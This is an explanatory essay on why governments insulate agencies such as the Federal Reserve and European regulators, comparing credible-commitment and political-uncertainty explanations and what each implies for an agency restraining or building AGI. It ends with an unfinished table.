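# Credible commitment and political uncertainty as explanations for insulating agencies, and what each implies for AGI

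## What it means to insulate an agency, and why it is puzzling

Governments usually keep firm control of the public bodies they create. A minister can give a department orders, replace its chief, cut its budget or reverse its decisions. For some agencies, however, legislators pass laws that make these things harder for ministers and presidents to do, and to some extent for the legislature itself. Political scientists call this insulation. Central banks are the best-known case, and many European regulators of electricity, telecommunications and financial markets are also insulated to some degree. Scholars have long asked why politicians would give up power in this way. The question now also bears on artificial intelligence, because a state might want to insulate an agency that restrains the most advanced AI systems, or one that builds them.

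### The tools of insulation

The Federal Reserve (the Fed), the central bank of the United States, has most of the features of an insulated agency. A Board of seven governors heads it and holds a majority on the twelve-member committee that sets interest rates. Section 10 of the Federal Reserve Act gives each governor a fourteen-year term, longer than three presidential terms. One term expires on 31 January of every even-numbered year, so a president who waits for terms to expire fills two of the seven seats in four years and reaches a majority only in the last year of a second term. Resignations can speed this up, but a replacement serves only the rest of the departing governor's term unless reappointed.

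The president chooses the Federal Reserve's governors, and the Senate must consent. Elected officials and members of the administration cannot sit on the Board, according to the Federal Reserve's account of its own independence. A governor who has served a full fourteen-year term cannot be reappointed. The chair is easier to change because that post lasts four years, but losing it does not remove anyone from the Board. Brookings' *Why is the Federal Reserve independent* (2025, since updated) notes that when Kevin Warsh succeeded Jerome Powell as chair in May 2026, Powell stayed on as a governor, with a term that runs to January 2028.

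A president may dismiss a governor only "for cause". This is for-cause removal protection, a rule that an official may lose the post only for stated faults and not for policy disagreement. The Act does not spell out what counts as cause, though the Federal Reserve is explicit that a governor's views on policy do not. (In June 2026 the Supreme Court upheld this protection for the Fed while striking down the equivalent rule at another agency, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026).)

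Funding can also insulate an agency. Congress controls most agencies partly by deciding each year what they may spend. The Fed's Board instead covers its costs by a levy on the twelve regional Reserve Banks, and under the Act this money does not count as government funds. The Fed system gets most of its income from interest on the government securities it owns, and it pays the remainder to the Treasury after covering its expenses. A congressional committee that dislikes high interest rates therefore has no annual appropriation it can threaten to cut.

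Insulation also depends on who can overrule a decision once the agency has made it. Nobody can directly overrule the Fed on interest rates. Neither the president nor Congress has to approve its monetary policy, according to the Atlanta Fed's *The Fed's Structure*. Congress does set the goals, maximum employment and stable prices, and it could rewrite the whole Act, although Brookings reports that no bill to change the Fed's mandate or governance has gone very far. Insulation varies among the Fed's powers, so it is more accurate to speak of insulating a particular power than a whole agency. Congress can overturn some of the Fed's rules on banks under a general statute for reviewing regulations, but that statute exempts rules on monetary policy. Emergency lending needs the Treasury Secretary's approval.

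American lawyers and scholars have tended to look at a narrower set of features, typically treating an agency as independent if it is a commission whose members serve fixed terms and can be dismissed only for cause. Selin (2013), in *What Makes an Agency Independent?*, coded 50 structural features of 321 US federal agencies and found that this definition misclassifies many of them. The Federal Communications Commission is usually listed as independent, yet no statute protects its members from dismissal. Six bureaus inside ordinary government departments do have members with that protection. Selin sorts the features into two groups, and an agency can be strong on one and weak on the other. The first group limits whom politicians can appoint or remove. For example, the board that oversees safety at US defence nuclear facilities may have no more than three members from one party, and all must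 be respected experts in nuclear safety without significant financial ties to the department they watch. The second group limits political review of the agency's decisions, for example by exempting it from sending draft rules to the White House budget office or by letting it go to court without the Attorney General.

### Scoring formal independence

To compare agencies across countries, researchers score such features numerically. The score measures formal independence, which is the insulation written into an agency's statute, and usually runs from 0 (none) to 1 (full). Gilardi (2005), in *The Formal Independence of Regulators*, built one such index for Western Europe by sending regulators' officials questionnaires about what their statutes provide. The index covers 106 cases in seventeen countries and seven sectors.

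Gilardi's index has five equally weighted dimensions: the status of the agency's head, the status of its management board, its relationship with government and parliament, its financial and organisational autonomy, and the extent of its regulatory powers. Within each dimension, every possible answer to a question has a value between 0 and 1. The electricity regulator below is hypothetical, but the values assigned to its provisions come from his published table.

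| Question | Provision for the invented regulator | Value |
|---|---|---|
| **Status of the agency head** | | |
| Term of office | 6 years | 0.80 |
| Who appoints? | The government collectively | 0.25 |
| Dismissal | Only for reasons unrelated to policy | 0.67 |
| Other government offices | Not allowed | 1.00 |
| Renewable? | Once | 0.50 |
| Is independence a formal requirement for appointment? | No | 0.00 |
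| **Financial and organisational autonomy** | | |
| Source of the budget | The government | 0.00 |
| Control of the budget | The government only | 0.00 |
| Internal organisation | The agency decides | 1.00 |
| Hiring and firing of staff | The agency decides | 1.00 |

If each question has equal weight within its dimension, the head's status averages 3.22 / 6, or 0.54, and financial and organisational autonomy averages 2.00 / 4, or 0.50. Each dimension has a weight of 0.20, so together they add 0.21 to the regulator's total, out of a possible 0.40. A term as long as a Fed governor's would have earned the full 1.00 on the first question, since Gilardi gives the top value to any term over eight years.

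About a fifth of Gilardi's cases score 0 because a ministry regulates the sector and no separate agency exists. The highest score is 0.83 and the mean is 0.41. Sweden's pharmaceuticals regulator scores 0.69 and Spain's electricity regulator scores 0.44.

The worked example also shows a weakness of adding features up. If the government could dismiss the head at its discretion, the value for dismissal would drop from 0.67 to 0, but the total would fall by only 0.02, even though a head who can lose the job over any unwelcome decision is in a very different position from one who cannot. The invented regulator also depends on the government for all its money, yet it scores 0.50 on the dimension that covers finances, because that dimension also counts its control over staff and organisation. Politicians need only one effective means of control, and an average can hide it. Selin avoids fixed weights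 by treating independence as a hidden quantity and estimating it statistically from the pattern of features across agencies. That helps with the weighting, but her data also come from statutes. Gilardi concedes that informal independence, meaning how free an agency's decisions are from government influence whatever the statute provides, is probably more important than formal independence and much harder to measure.

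### Why insulation is puzzling

Economists and political scientists analyse delegation as a relation between a principal, who hands over some of its authority, and an agent, who uses it on the principal's behalf. The principal gains because the agent knows more or has more time. But the agent may use its freedom for its own ends. Economists call this moral hazard when the principal cannot fully observe or punish what the agent does.

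The standard theory suggests two precautions. The first is to choose an agent who shares the principal's aims, because such an agent will make roughly the choices the principal would have made with the same knowledge. Political scientists call this the ally principle. It holds most clearly when the candidates differ only in their aims. If they also differ in ability, a principal may sensibly accept a more capable agent whose aims are a little further from its own. The second precaution is to keep controls, such as the power to dismiss the agent, withhold money or reverse a bad decision.

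Insulation conflicts with both the controls and the ally principle. The statute removes those controls. A president can nominate an ally to the Fed, but that governor may still be in office three presidential terms later, under presidents who would have chosen somebody else. And if the ally changes their mind in the second year, the president who appointed them can do little about it.

Few politicians could set an interest rate or judge whether a new drug is safe. Their need for experts explains why they delegate, but not why they give up control. A health minister can fill a department with pharmacologists, follow their advice on nearly every drug and keep the right to overrule them. Perhaps some good specialists refuse to work on those terms, but ministries and armies employ many capable people who accept them. Gilardi concludes that expertise is unlikely to be the main reason for creating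 independent regulators, and that the question is why governments delegate to an *independent* agent when a dependent one was available.

Two explanations have attracted most of the attention. The credible commitment explanation is that a government insulates an agency so that others will believe a promise the government would later be tempted to break. Economists call this problem time inconsistency. The government deliberately limits its own freedom by giving the decision to people it cannot easily direct or dismiss.

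The political uncertainty explanation is that those in power insulate an agency because they may lose office to rivals who would undo their policy. They accept limits on themselves in order to limit whoever comes next.

Insulating an agency binds both the government that does it (self-binding) and the governments that follow (binding others). The explanations disagree about which of these effects the creators wanted. For a government that fears its rivals, self-binding is a drawback, as Gilardi notes. A third possible motive is to have somebody else take the blame when regulation fails. Gilardi mentions this as a possible reason why some consumer protection agencies score higher than one would expect from a concern for credibility.

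On either account the insulation has to last, which depends partly on how hard the law is to change. A veto player is an actor who must agree before the law can change. A country where one disciplined party controls a single-chamber parliament may have only one, while in the United States a bill normally needs the House, the Senate and the president. Having many veto players makes an agency's statute hard to repeal, but it makes ordinary policy hard to repeal too, so it is less clear that the government needed an insulated agency in the first place. Scholars disagree about which of these considerations matters more.

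### Why the question arises for AI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. A state that expects or fears AGI might set up a restraint body, an agency with the power to delay, limit or forbid the training or release of AI systems on safety grounds. Its decisions could be damaging to the government of the day. If ministers can reverse a refusal within a week, the refusal offers little protection once a domestic company promises jobs or a foreign competitor seems to be ahead. A state might also start a state-run AGI project, a government-owned or government-directed programme to build AGI. The concern there is who gives the orders, because a party that expects to lose the next election has reason to worry about what its opponents would do with such a system.

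In both cases somebody is likely to propose long terms, for-cause protection or a separate budget, by analogy with central banks. Whether the analogy is good depends on why governments insulated central banks. A government that wants others to believe its promise has to persuade them that it has limited its own ability to break it, while a coalition that fears its successors cares mostly about whether the arrangement will survive them. The government and the coalition may therefore support different laws at different times.

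Even a correct explanation of why an agency was insulated would leave open what it goes on to do and whether creating it was wise. In 2026, the Federal Reserve says that the long, staggered terms of its Board members help shield the Board from day-to-day political pressure. But the fourteen-year terms date from the Banking Act of 1935, and the members of Congress who voted for them may have had other reasons.

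There is less evidence than one might expect about how insulating an agency affects what it does. Berry and Gersen, in *Agency Design and Political Control*, found virtually no empirical work linking the structure of US agencies to how they respond to politicians. They attribute this to the difficulty of designing such research. An agency's structure rarely changes, so there is no before and after to compare, and there is no common measure for decisions as different as issuing an environmental rule and blocking a merger. They therefore studied a task that many agencies share, distributing federal money among congressional districts. They found that the extent of political appointments in an agency's upper ranks affects how far its spending responds to politics, but this tells us little about the effects of long terms or for-cause protection. For European regulators, Gilardi wrote in 2005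 that nobody really knew whether independent agencies made a difference to policy.

How well an agency performs is a separate question from how insulated it is. Berry and Gersen note that an accountable institution need not perform well, and that making officials more accountable can lead to worse decisions. An insulated agency need not perform well either. Gilardi counts lost democratic legitimacy among the drawbacks of independence, and thinks the arrangement acceptable only if the agencies deliver good results. A restraint body could be fully insulated and still misjudge which AI systems are dangerous, and its protections would then make the mistake harder to correct.

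## The credible commitment explanation

The credible commitment explanation rests on the claim that a government can be worse off because it is free to change its mind. Economists first showed this for public policy in general and then for inflation. They proposed an insulated agency as the remedy only later.

### Why people disbelieve a sensible promise

Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, gave the example of a flood plain. Suppose it would be best for society if nobody built houses there, but if people did, protecting the houses with dams and levees would be worth the cost. The government announces that it will never build these protections. If people believed this, they would live elsewhere. But they can see that once there are enough houses, the government will prefer protecting them to letting them flood. So people build houses there, and the army's engineers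 then build the dams and levees.

The government in this example announces its plan for dams to influence where people live, but it makes the actual decision about dams after people have settled, when it can no longer influence them. The plan that was best when the government announced it is therefore no longer best when the time comes to carry it out. This problem is called time inconsistency. Kydland and Prescott stress that it arises even though the government takes the whole future into account each time it decides. The problem also doesn't depend on citizens disagreeing with one another. Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, thinks the surprising part of the result is that it holds even in a society of identical households.

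Kydland and Prescott formalize the point in a two-period model. A government that decides afresh in the second period considers only what its policy will do from then on. To find the best overall plan, it must also consider how people's expectations of that policy affect what they do in the first period. This adds one term to the model, the effect of later policy on earlier decisions multiplied by the effect of those decisions on welfare. If either effect is zero, the term vanishes and the government loses nothing by deciding as it goes along.

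Patents have the same structure. Once someone has invented a drug, society would gain most by letting every manufacturer copy it. Few people recommend this, because future inventors would expect the same treatment and have less reason to develop new drugs.

Kydland and Prescott had a rule in mind, not an agency. A law against building on the flood plain would work, as would the kind of rule that the St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion* sums up as "no flood relief, period." The case for an insulated agency needs a further argument, which economists developed mainly for inflation.

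### The inflation model

Employers and workers often agree wages in advance, based on the inflation they expect. If prices then rise faster than expected, labour becomes cheaper in real terms, firms hire more people and unemployment falls for a while. Barro and Gordon (1983), in *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy*, point out that even a well-meaning government may want surprise inflation, because income taxes and unemployment benefits can leave people working less than would be best for society. It also reduces the real value of government debt. The United States owed about $1 trillion in 1981, so by their estimate each percentage point of surprise inflation was worth about $10 billion to the government.

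Barro and Gordon write their model as a cost to minimise. Turned round into a payoff to maximise, it is

payoff = b × (actual inflation − expected inflation) − ½ × a × (actual inflation)²

The first term is the benefit of surprising people, and b measures its size. The second term is the harm from inflation itself, which a measures and which grows faster as inflation rises.

If b = 4 and a = 1, then once people have formed their expectations, one more point of inflation brings a benefit of 4 and does harm equal to the current inflation rate. The government therefore does best by raising inflation until the harm equals the benefit, at b/a, or 4%, whatever people expected.

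| People expect | The government delivers | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% (keeps its promise) | 0 |
| 0% | 4% (breaks its promise) | 8 |
| 4% | 4% (does what people foresaw) | −8 |
| 4% | 0% (keeps its promise anyway) | −16 |

If people believe a promise of zero inflation, keeping it yields 0 and breaking it with 4% inflation yields 4 × 4 − ½ × 16, or 8. But people can work this out, so they expect 4% inflation and set wages accordingly. Inflation of 4% then surprises nobody and creates no jobs, but it still does harm, so the payoff is −8. Everyone would have preferred zero inflation, but a government that is free to choose cannot achieve it just by promising.

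The last row shows why being determined to keep inflation at zero doesn't solve the government's problem. If people expect 4% inflation and the government delivers zero, wages turn out too high for the prices firms can charge, and unemployment rises. If the government can't convince people that inflation will be zero, it does better to deliver the inflation they expect.

Barro and Gordon examine whether a government could earn trust by keeping its word year after year. They assume that if it breaks a promise, people expect the high rate for one period and then trust it again. A government that breaks a promise of zero inflation gains 8 now and loses 8 in the next period. Since a later loss counts for less than a present gain, it breaks that promise, but it can keep a less ambitious one. With the numbers above, a government that values the next period's payoff at 90% of the present one can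 keep a promise of about 0.2% inflation. If it values the next period's payoff at only half, the lowest rate it can credibly promise is about 1.3%.

So a patient government may hardly need an agency, but elected governments may not be patient. Rogoff, in *Social Institutions for Overcoming Monetary Policy Credibility Problems*, a 1986 conference paper, calls reputation fragile because it depends on the public settling on one favourable set of beliefs out of many possible ones. Under some of the others, the government never acquires a reputation at all.

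### A central banker who dislikes inflation more

A fixed rule that the government could not break would also get society to the first row of the table. But nobody can write a rule in advance that covers every event. Rogoff mentions war, when a government might have good reason to suspend a rule on inflation. To allow for this, lawmakers would have to define what counts as a war, and the government could abuse a vague exception.

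Rogoff (1985), in *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target*, proposed giving the decision to somebody who dislikes inflation more than society does. Economists call this person a conservative central banker, where "conservative" refers only to inflation. Suppose the banker's a is 4 while everyone else's is still 1. The banker raises inflation only to b/a = 4/4, or 1%. People know whom the government has appointed, so they expect 1%. Because this inflation doesn't surprise anyone, it creates no extra jobs. Society's payoff, calculated with its own a of 1, is −½ × 1, or −0.5, compared with −8 without the banker.

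The government will regret the arrangement each time people have set their wages. If people expect 1% inflation, switching to 4% would yield 4 × 3 − 8 = 4 instead of −0.5. Rogoff therefore expects Congress to complain that the banker keeps interest rates too high but still reappoint the same person, because the appointment keeps down next year's expected inflation. So public quarrels between politicians and a central bank are not evidence against this explanation.

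*The politics of central bank independence* (de Haan and Eijffinger, 2016) emphasises that the banker must both be insulated from the government and have different aims. An independent banker who shared the government's aims would choose 4%, as the government would. A conservative banker whom the government could overrule at will would make no difference either. A government might therefore depart from the ally principle, because an ally would give in to the same temptation.

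The drawback is a weaker response to shocks. If a sudden rise in the price of oil throws people out of work, some extra inflation can save jobs, but a banker who cares less about employment will allow less inflation. *Independent Utility Regulators* (Levine, Stern and Trillas, 2003) sets out a version of the model in which the difference can be calculated. If a point of surprise inflation raises employment by one point, a government that gives employment and inflation equal weight offsets half of a blow to employment. A banker who gives employment a quarter of that weight offsets only a fifth. Average inflation falls by three-quarters, as in the example above, but each recession is worse. This is why Rogoff concludes that the ideal banker puts a large but finite weight on inflation.

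In 1992, Susanne Lohmann suggested an improvement in which the government keeps the right to override the banker but suffers a penalty for using it, perhaps the embarrassment of giving the order in public. In an ordinary year of the example, overriding the banker would raise the government's payoff by 4.5, from −0.5 to 4. If the penalty is 5, the government leaves the banker alone in ordinary years and overrides only when a shock makes the gain larger than the penalty. Levine and colleagues describe Lohmann's scheme as a rule with an escape clause, which prescribes zero inflation after small shocks and allows discretion after large ones. Without a penalty, inflation would go back to 4%, and if the penalty were extremely large, the government would never override the banker.

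The agent's different aims can also come from the law rather than temperament. *Optimal Inflation Targets, 'Conservative' Central Banks, and Linear Inflation Contracts* proposes a central bank that weighs inflation and employment as society does but has a target below the inflation rate society wants. In the example, the bank is told to aim for −4%, and the usual upward pull of 4 points brings inflation to zero. Unlike Rogoff's banker, it would also respond to shocks as fully as society would like. This works in the simplest models, where unemployment in one year does not carry over into the next, and it would mean giving the bank a target that everybody expected it to miss. Still, it suggests that a well-written mandate can partly replace the conservative temperament Rogoff relied on.

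### Investors with sunk costs

The same argument applies to electricity, water and telecommunications, where companies have large sunk costs, meaning they spend heavily on equipment that they can't move or sell afterwards. Suppose an electricity company has running costs of 300 and could reduce them to 150 by spending 100 on a new network. The regulator promises to let it collect 250 from its customers, which would cover the network and the running costs. But once the network is built, the company will keep operating as long as it collects 150, and a government that wants to please voters can cut prices to that level. The company foresees this and doesn't invest, so customers keep paying 300 instead of 250.

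These figures are invented, but Levine and colleagues derive the same ordering of prices from a formal model. The price is lowest after a broken promise, the promised price comes next, and the price is highest when nobody believes the promise. In practice, investors who fear a broken promise may still invest but demand a higher return, which customers eventually pay for. Levine and colleagues cite comparative research by Brian Levy and Pablo Spiller for cases in which this fear has greatly reduced investment.

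The remedy is again an agent with different aims, in this case a regulator who gives more weight to the company's profits than the government does. In the inflation model, a slightly more conservative central banker brings slightly lower inflation, but in Levine and colleagues' utilities model, a regulator who favours the company only slightly brings no investment, because the company invests only if it expects to recover its costs. Investment begins once the bias passes a threshold. If the bias is much stronger, prices rise so far that consumers would have been better off without the regulator.

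A government can protect investors in electricity companies through the regulator's legal duties, without having to find officials who favour the companies. British law gave the gas and electricity regulator a duty to protect consumers, and the Utilities Act 2000 defined these as both existing and future consumers. Levine and colleagues argue that this kind of wording is meant to rule out price cuts that would please current customers but leave future ones without a working network. They also see the creation of Britain's telecommunications regulator, Oftel, in 1984 as partly a way to reassure the shareholders of the newly privatised BT.

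There is some evidence for the credible commitment explanation. One study of 38 countries between 1977 and 1997 found that governments with sound regulation earned more from privatisation. But those governments may also have differed from others in many other ways that investors like, so it's hard to say how much of the extra revenue was due to the regulator.

Majone (2000), in *The Credibility Crisis of Community Regulation*, extends Rogoff's reasoning to economic and social regulation. He argues that elected politicians have short horizons and cannot commit themselves to long-term policies, because they hold office for a limited time and a new majority may legitimately undo what they did. Delegating to a regulator lets them make such commitments. He notes that governments usually choose agency heads partly for their personal dedication to goals such as competition or environmental protection.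 Like Rogoff's banker, these people therefore tend to care more about the agency's statutory aims than the government or the typical voter does.

Majone's extension is plausible for some agencies, but it is less precise than the models. In the utilities case, it is clear who has to believe the promise and what they will do if they don't. This may be much less clear for an environmental regulator. In Kydland and Prescott's account, a government is tempted to break its promises even if it stays in office forever. Majone adds the risk that a new majority will want something else, which is the starting point of the political uncertainty explanation.

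### What the explanation requires

Credible commitment can explain why a government insulated an agency only if three conditions hold. The first is that the government faces a temptation that people can foresee and that is large enough to matter. If b in the inflation model were 1 instead of 4, a government left to itself would choose 1% inflation and the payoff would be −0.5. That is no worse than what Rogoff's banker achieves in the original example, and the government would still be free to respond to shocks, so it would have little reason to give up control.

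The explanation also requires an audience that acts differently if it believes the promise. This follows from the extra term in Kydland and Prescott's model, which is zero if nobody's expectations affect their actions. House buyers, wage earners and electricity companies all act on their expectations. By contrast, a government might resolve to keep mining companies out of a wilderness, expecting to be tempted later by the revenue. If no company, resident or investor behaves differently in the meantime because of the resolution, the government loses nothing by being disbelieved. It might still want to bind itself or its successors, but for some other reason.

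Finally, the government must find an agent who does not share the temptation, and the audience must be able to recognise one. The economist Matthew Canzoneri objected that the public can never be certain what a central banker wants. Rogoff replied that it doesn't need to be, because people can learn something from a candidate's career, friends and past statements, as they do with politicians. He also suggested long and overlapping terms of office, like those of the Federal Reserve's governors, because officials who will still be there in ten years have more reason to protect the bank's reputation.

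All of this assumes that the government cannot take the power back when it is tempted to. Levine and colleagues regard that assumption as the main theoretical weakness of Rogoff's solution, since it means that a government unable to commit to a policy can still commit to leaving a particular person in charge.

### Whether a biased adviser would be enough

Even if every condition holds, a government might solve the problem without giving up its authority. *Delegation versus Communication in the Organization of Government* (Ludema and Olofsgård, 2006) compares a government that lets an agent decide with one that keeps the decision and asks the agent for advice. In both cases, the government chooses the agent and can pick someone whose aims differ from its own.

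In their model, a firm will invest only if it expects the government to support it. The firm and the agent know what the support will cost the public, but the government does not. Suppose the cost is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 million. Once the firm has built its factory, the government would pay up to 80 million to support it. Before then, it would rather set a lower limit, because it would prefer the firm not to build at all if support will be expensive.

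Suppose first that the lower limit is 72 million, so the temptation is mild. The government appoints an adviser known to recommend support only if it costs less than 72 million. If the adviser recommends against support, the government infers that the cost is between 72 and 100 million, or 86 million on average. That is more than the 80 million it would be willing to pay, so it refuses. If the adviser recommends support, the average cost is 36 million and the government agrees. The firm foresees this and invests only when the cost is below 72 million, so the government gets the outcome it wanted without delegating anything.

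If the lower limit is 40 million, the temptation is severe and the same method fails. An adviser with a limit of 40 million will object to any cost between 40 and 100 million. The average cost in that range is 70 million, which the government is willing to pay, so it ignores the objection. The strictest adviser whose advice it would still follow has a limit of 60 million. With that adviser, the government still supports some factories it would have preferred the firm never to build. An agent with a limit of 40 million and the authority to decide would refuse them, so delegation is strictly better.

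Ludema and Olofsgård also show that advice can be strictly better than delegation if the government doesn't yet know how much it will later care about the firm, for instance because an election might depend on one factory. A government that has delegated the decision must accept the agent's view, whereas one that only asked for advice can disregard it. They call this political uncertainty, but it concerns the pressures on one government, not the risk that rivals will replace it. In one version of their model, the government prefers advice whenever its limit before the factory exists is more than three-quarters of its limit afterwards.

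This objection is serious because it means a foreseeable temptation is not enough to explain insulation. In many cases a government could appoint a stern adviser and keep the final say, and governments often do. Ludema and Olofsgård note that the US International Trade Commission only makes recommendations to the president on some kinds of import protection but decides the outcome on others. Agencies concerned with taxes and spending also tend to supply estimates or advice, even in countries where an independent central bank sets interest rates.

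However, the adviser's influence depends on the government's ignorance. If ministers could find out for themselves that supporting the factory would cost 75 million, they would pay, whatever the adviser had said. In Barro and Gordon's basic model, the government and everyone else know that surprise inflation would help employment, so a stern adviser has no information to withhold. The case for insulation is therefore strongest when the temptation is severe, or when the government can see for itself what it would gain by giving in.

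## The political uncertainty explanation

Between 1890 and 1930, US tariffs went up and down with elections. Republicans raised them in 1890, Democrats cut them in 1894, and Republicans raised them again in 1897. A second Democratic cut, in 1913, lasted until Republicans raised tariffs in 1922. One party held the House, the Senate and the presidency each time, as de Figueiredo notes in *Electoral Competition, Political Uncertainty and Policy Insulation* (2001). (The pattern has one exception, a Republican cut in 1909.)

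The Democrats of 1894 would presumably have kept tariffs low if they had stayed in power, but they lost it to a party that had wanted high tariffs all along. Neither party had broken a promise. The political uncertainty explanation starts from this replacement risk, the chance that a government with different preferences will take over, so it applies even to a government that is fully confident in its own future decisions.

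### Whoever wins office inherits the agency

The political scientist Terry Moe gave this explanation its best-known form in a 1989 essay, *The Politics of Bureaucratic Structure*, and a 1990 chapter, *The Politics of Structural Choice*. He begins with interest groups because he thinks legislators mostly create the kinds of agency that organised groups ask for. Wikisum's *Moe*, graduate students' notes on the 1989 essay, quotes him as saying that "it does not make much sense to start with politicians."

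Suppose environmental groups have enough influence this year to persuade Congress to create a pollution agency. They can shape its powers and procedures, but a winning group "does not own what it creates," as Moe wrote in a passage that de Figueiredo quotes. If industry groups prevail after the next election, they inherit the agency and may lawfully cut its budget, put people who dislike its work in charge or give it new orders. The environmental groups can't sign a contract with the next Congress to prevent this, as a company could with a customer it feared would back out of a deal, and sue if it is broken.

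The groups can't reliably protect the agency by keeping close control of it, because the controls belong to an office and pass to whoever holds it next. If this president can dismiss the agency's head at will, so can the next one. The groups therefore want to take the controls away from all politicians, including their own allies. In Moe's account, they give up some of their own influence over the agency to keep their opponents from controlling it.

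Moe lists several ways the winning group can insulate an agency. It can ask for a detailed statute that specifies what the agency must do and how it must make decisions. It can press for few political appointees and a staff of scientists, lawyers or other professionals, who tend to defend their autonomy. It can oppose formal powers of oversight and try to place the agency in a friendly part of the government. It can also make the agency work more like a court, with hearings, written records and appeals, so that a telephone call from a politician has less influence on its decisions.

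Only some of these measures would raise an agency's score for formal independence. A detailed statute, for example, protects a policy from later politicians partly by leaving the agency's officials little freedom to change it.

Moe expects statutes that insulate agencies to survive in the United States, because the many veto players make repealing a law as hard as passing one. In a 1994 article, he and Michael Caldwell argued that parliamentary systems lack this protection, because a new majority can repeal its predecessor's statute and any insulation in it.

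The tariff history suggests that American laws are less durable than they have been made to sound, since a party that wins both chambers and the presidency can undo a good deal of earlier law. It also shows how a party might respond to that risk. Republicans controlled both chambers in eighteen of the thirty Congresses between 1871 and 1931, and Democrats in only five. When the Democrats were back in power in 1934, they passed the Reciprocal Trade Agreements Act. This went further than cutting tariffs again, as it moved control of tariff policy from Congress to the president. De Figueiredo sees this as a usually weaker party trying to make its policy last. The president is an elected politician, so this was not insulation in the usual sense, but it had the same purpose.

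### Drift by the agency and drift by later coalitions

Even a law that is hard to repeal may not fully protect the coalition that passed it, because most statutes leave many decisions to the agency that applies them. The agency's officials may follow their own preferences instead of the coalition's, which political scientists call bureaucratic drift. A later majority may also push the agency in a new direction through appointments, budgets and hearings without amending the statute, which is called coalitional drift. Murray Horn and Kenneth Shepsle drew the distinction in a 1989 commentary, and Shepsle developed it in a 1992 article.

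They pointed out that a remedy for one kind of drift tends to make the other worse. For example, a coalition in Congress might create an agency to protect wetlands and worry that its staff will be too lenient with developers. It could fund the agency one year at a time and have a committee question its head every month. This would keep the staff strict while the coalition controlled the committee, but if the developers' allies took over, they could use the same budget and hearings to make the agency lenient. The coalition could instead give the head a ten-year term and the agency permanent funding. Later majorities would then have little control over the agency, but the coalition would also have little control if the staff were lenient from the start.

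A coalition that expects to lose power soon has more to fear from the next majority than from its own officials, so it will want more insulation. If it expects to stay in power, its officials are the greater danger, and it will want to keep its controls over them.

This also helps to explain why a government might insulate an agency even in a country with many veto players. Veto players make a statute hard to amend, but much of what matters may happen without an amendment. A president who could never get Congress to repeal a pollution law may still be able to appoint somebody who seldom enforces it.

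### Stacking the deck

In *Structure and Process, Politics and Policy* (1989), Matthew McCubbins, Roger Noll and Barry Weingast describe how a coalition can limit both kinds of drift without deciding every case in advance. They treat an agency's structure and procedures as an agreement among the legislators and the president who enact the law. Each of them will later have reason to press the agency for a policy they prefer to the agreed one, and the procedures limit how far any of them can succeed.

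In a 1987 article, they called one such method "stacking the deck". The coalition designs the agency's procedures to keep favouring the groups that won. It can do this by specifying who may take part in the agency's decisions, what evidence it must consider and who has to prove what.

One of their examples is the burden of proof. A company must show that a new drug is safe and effective before selling it in the United States, so the drug stays off the market if the evidence is unclear. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, however, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had to show that a chemical posed an unreasonable risk before restricting it, which kept chemicals on sale when the evidence was unclear. Two equally careful agencies could therefore treat equally uncertain products in opposite ways, whoever was president. Congress left the rule on chemicals largely unchanged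 until 2016.

Stacking the deck has an advantage over a detailed statute, because the coalition doesn't have to foresee which drugs or chemicals will come up. The favoured groups will notice new issues themselves and use their procedural rights, if necessary in court. A later majority can appoint a new agency head, who must still follow the procedures. McCubbins, Noll and Weingast (2005) say in *The Political Economy of Law* that such procedures are meant to shape the decisions of future elected officials, as well as those of agencies and courts.

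The history of the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how US federal agencies make rules and decide cases, fits this account fairly well. In 1940 President Roosevelt, a Democrat, vetoed a bill that would have imposed stricter procedures on federal agencies and given the courts more power to review them. In 1946 a Democratic Congress passed the Administrative Procedure Act and a Democratic president signed it. The Democrats lost both chambers a few months later. They may have accepted such limits in 1946, after refusing them in 1940, because they now expected Republicans to control the agencies they had built. But the 1946 Act was also milder than the earlier bill, so they may instead have accepted it because they preferred its terms.

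The method does not always work. One study looked at how the agency that ran Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people, set doctors' fees under a new payment system. The agency responded more to doctors who expected to lose from the new system than to those Congress had meant to benefit. The losers used the opportunity to take part at least as effectively as the winners.

Moe's more basic complaint, according to Wikisum, was that McCubbins and his colleagues had described the bargain among the winners correctly but ignored that the winners then force the result on everybody else. In Moe's account, the losing groups have not agreed to the agency and want it to fail, and they often have enough power to influence its design.

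### Why Moe expects such agencies to work badly

"American public bureaucracy is not designed to be effective," Moe wrote in the 1989 essay, which Wikisum quotes. The winning group wants its agency to do its job but also wants to protect it from later governments, and the protections make it less effective. Detailed rules stop officials from adapting to new facts, and hearings and appeals slow them down. Moe thinks no group would choose such a design on technical grounds alone.

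Compromise weakens agencies further, because the winners usually need some of their opponents' votes and the opponents demand a weaker agency in return. The opponents ask for procedures that let them delay decisions and for ways for friendly politicians to intervene later. Voters hold presidents responsible for the whole government, so presidents then add their own controls to make agencies follow presidential priorities.

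One of Moe's cases is the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which enforces workplace safety under a 1970 law. Labour unions feared that a later government would let the agency do nothing, so they secured provisions that forced it to act. Business groups could not stop the law, but they got the work split among several bodies, including a separate institute for research and a separate commission to hear employers' appeals. De Figueiredo reports that, in Moe's view, the influence business gained over the agency's structure crippled OSHA.

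A cumbersome agency is therefore not by itself evidence that its creators feared losing office. Hearings and appeals appear on both of Moe's lists. The winners may want them for protection against later politicians, and the losers for obstruction. To know why an agency has them, a historian would have to find out who asked for them.

### When insulation is worth its cost

A small model, made up for illustration and not part of Moe's work, shows how the risk of losing office combines with the drawbacks of insulation. A party's own policy, run by an agency it fully controls, is worth 1 to it each year. Its rival's policy is worth −s, where s is the harm the party thinks the rival would do. An insulated version of the party's own policy is worth 1 − c whoever is in office, where c is the value it gives up in control and effectiveness. The party holds office in any given year with probability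 p.

Without insulation, the party gets 1 when it is in office and −s when it is not, which averages p − (1 − p)s. With insulation, it always gets 1 − c. Insulation is therefore better when

(1 − p)(1 + s) > c

The left side is the party's chance of being out of office multiplied by what it would then lose, the difference between 1 and −s. The right side is the cost of protection. The table uses c = 0.6.

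| Chance of holding office | No insulation, moderate rival (s = 1) | No insulation, feared rival (s = 5) | Insulation |
|---|---|---|---|
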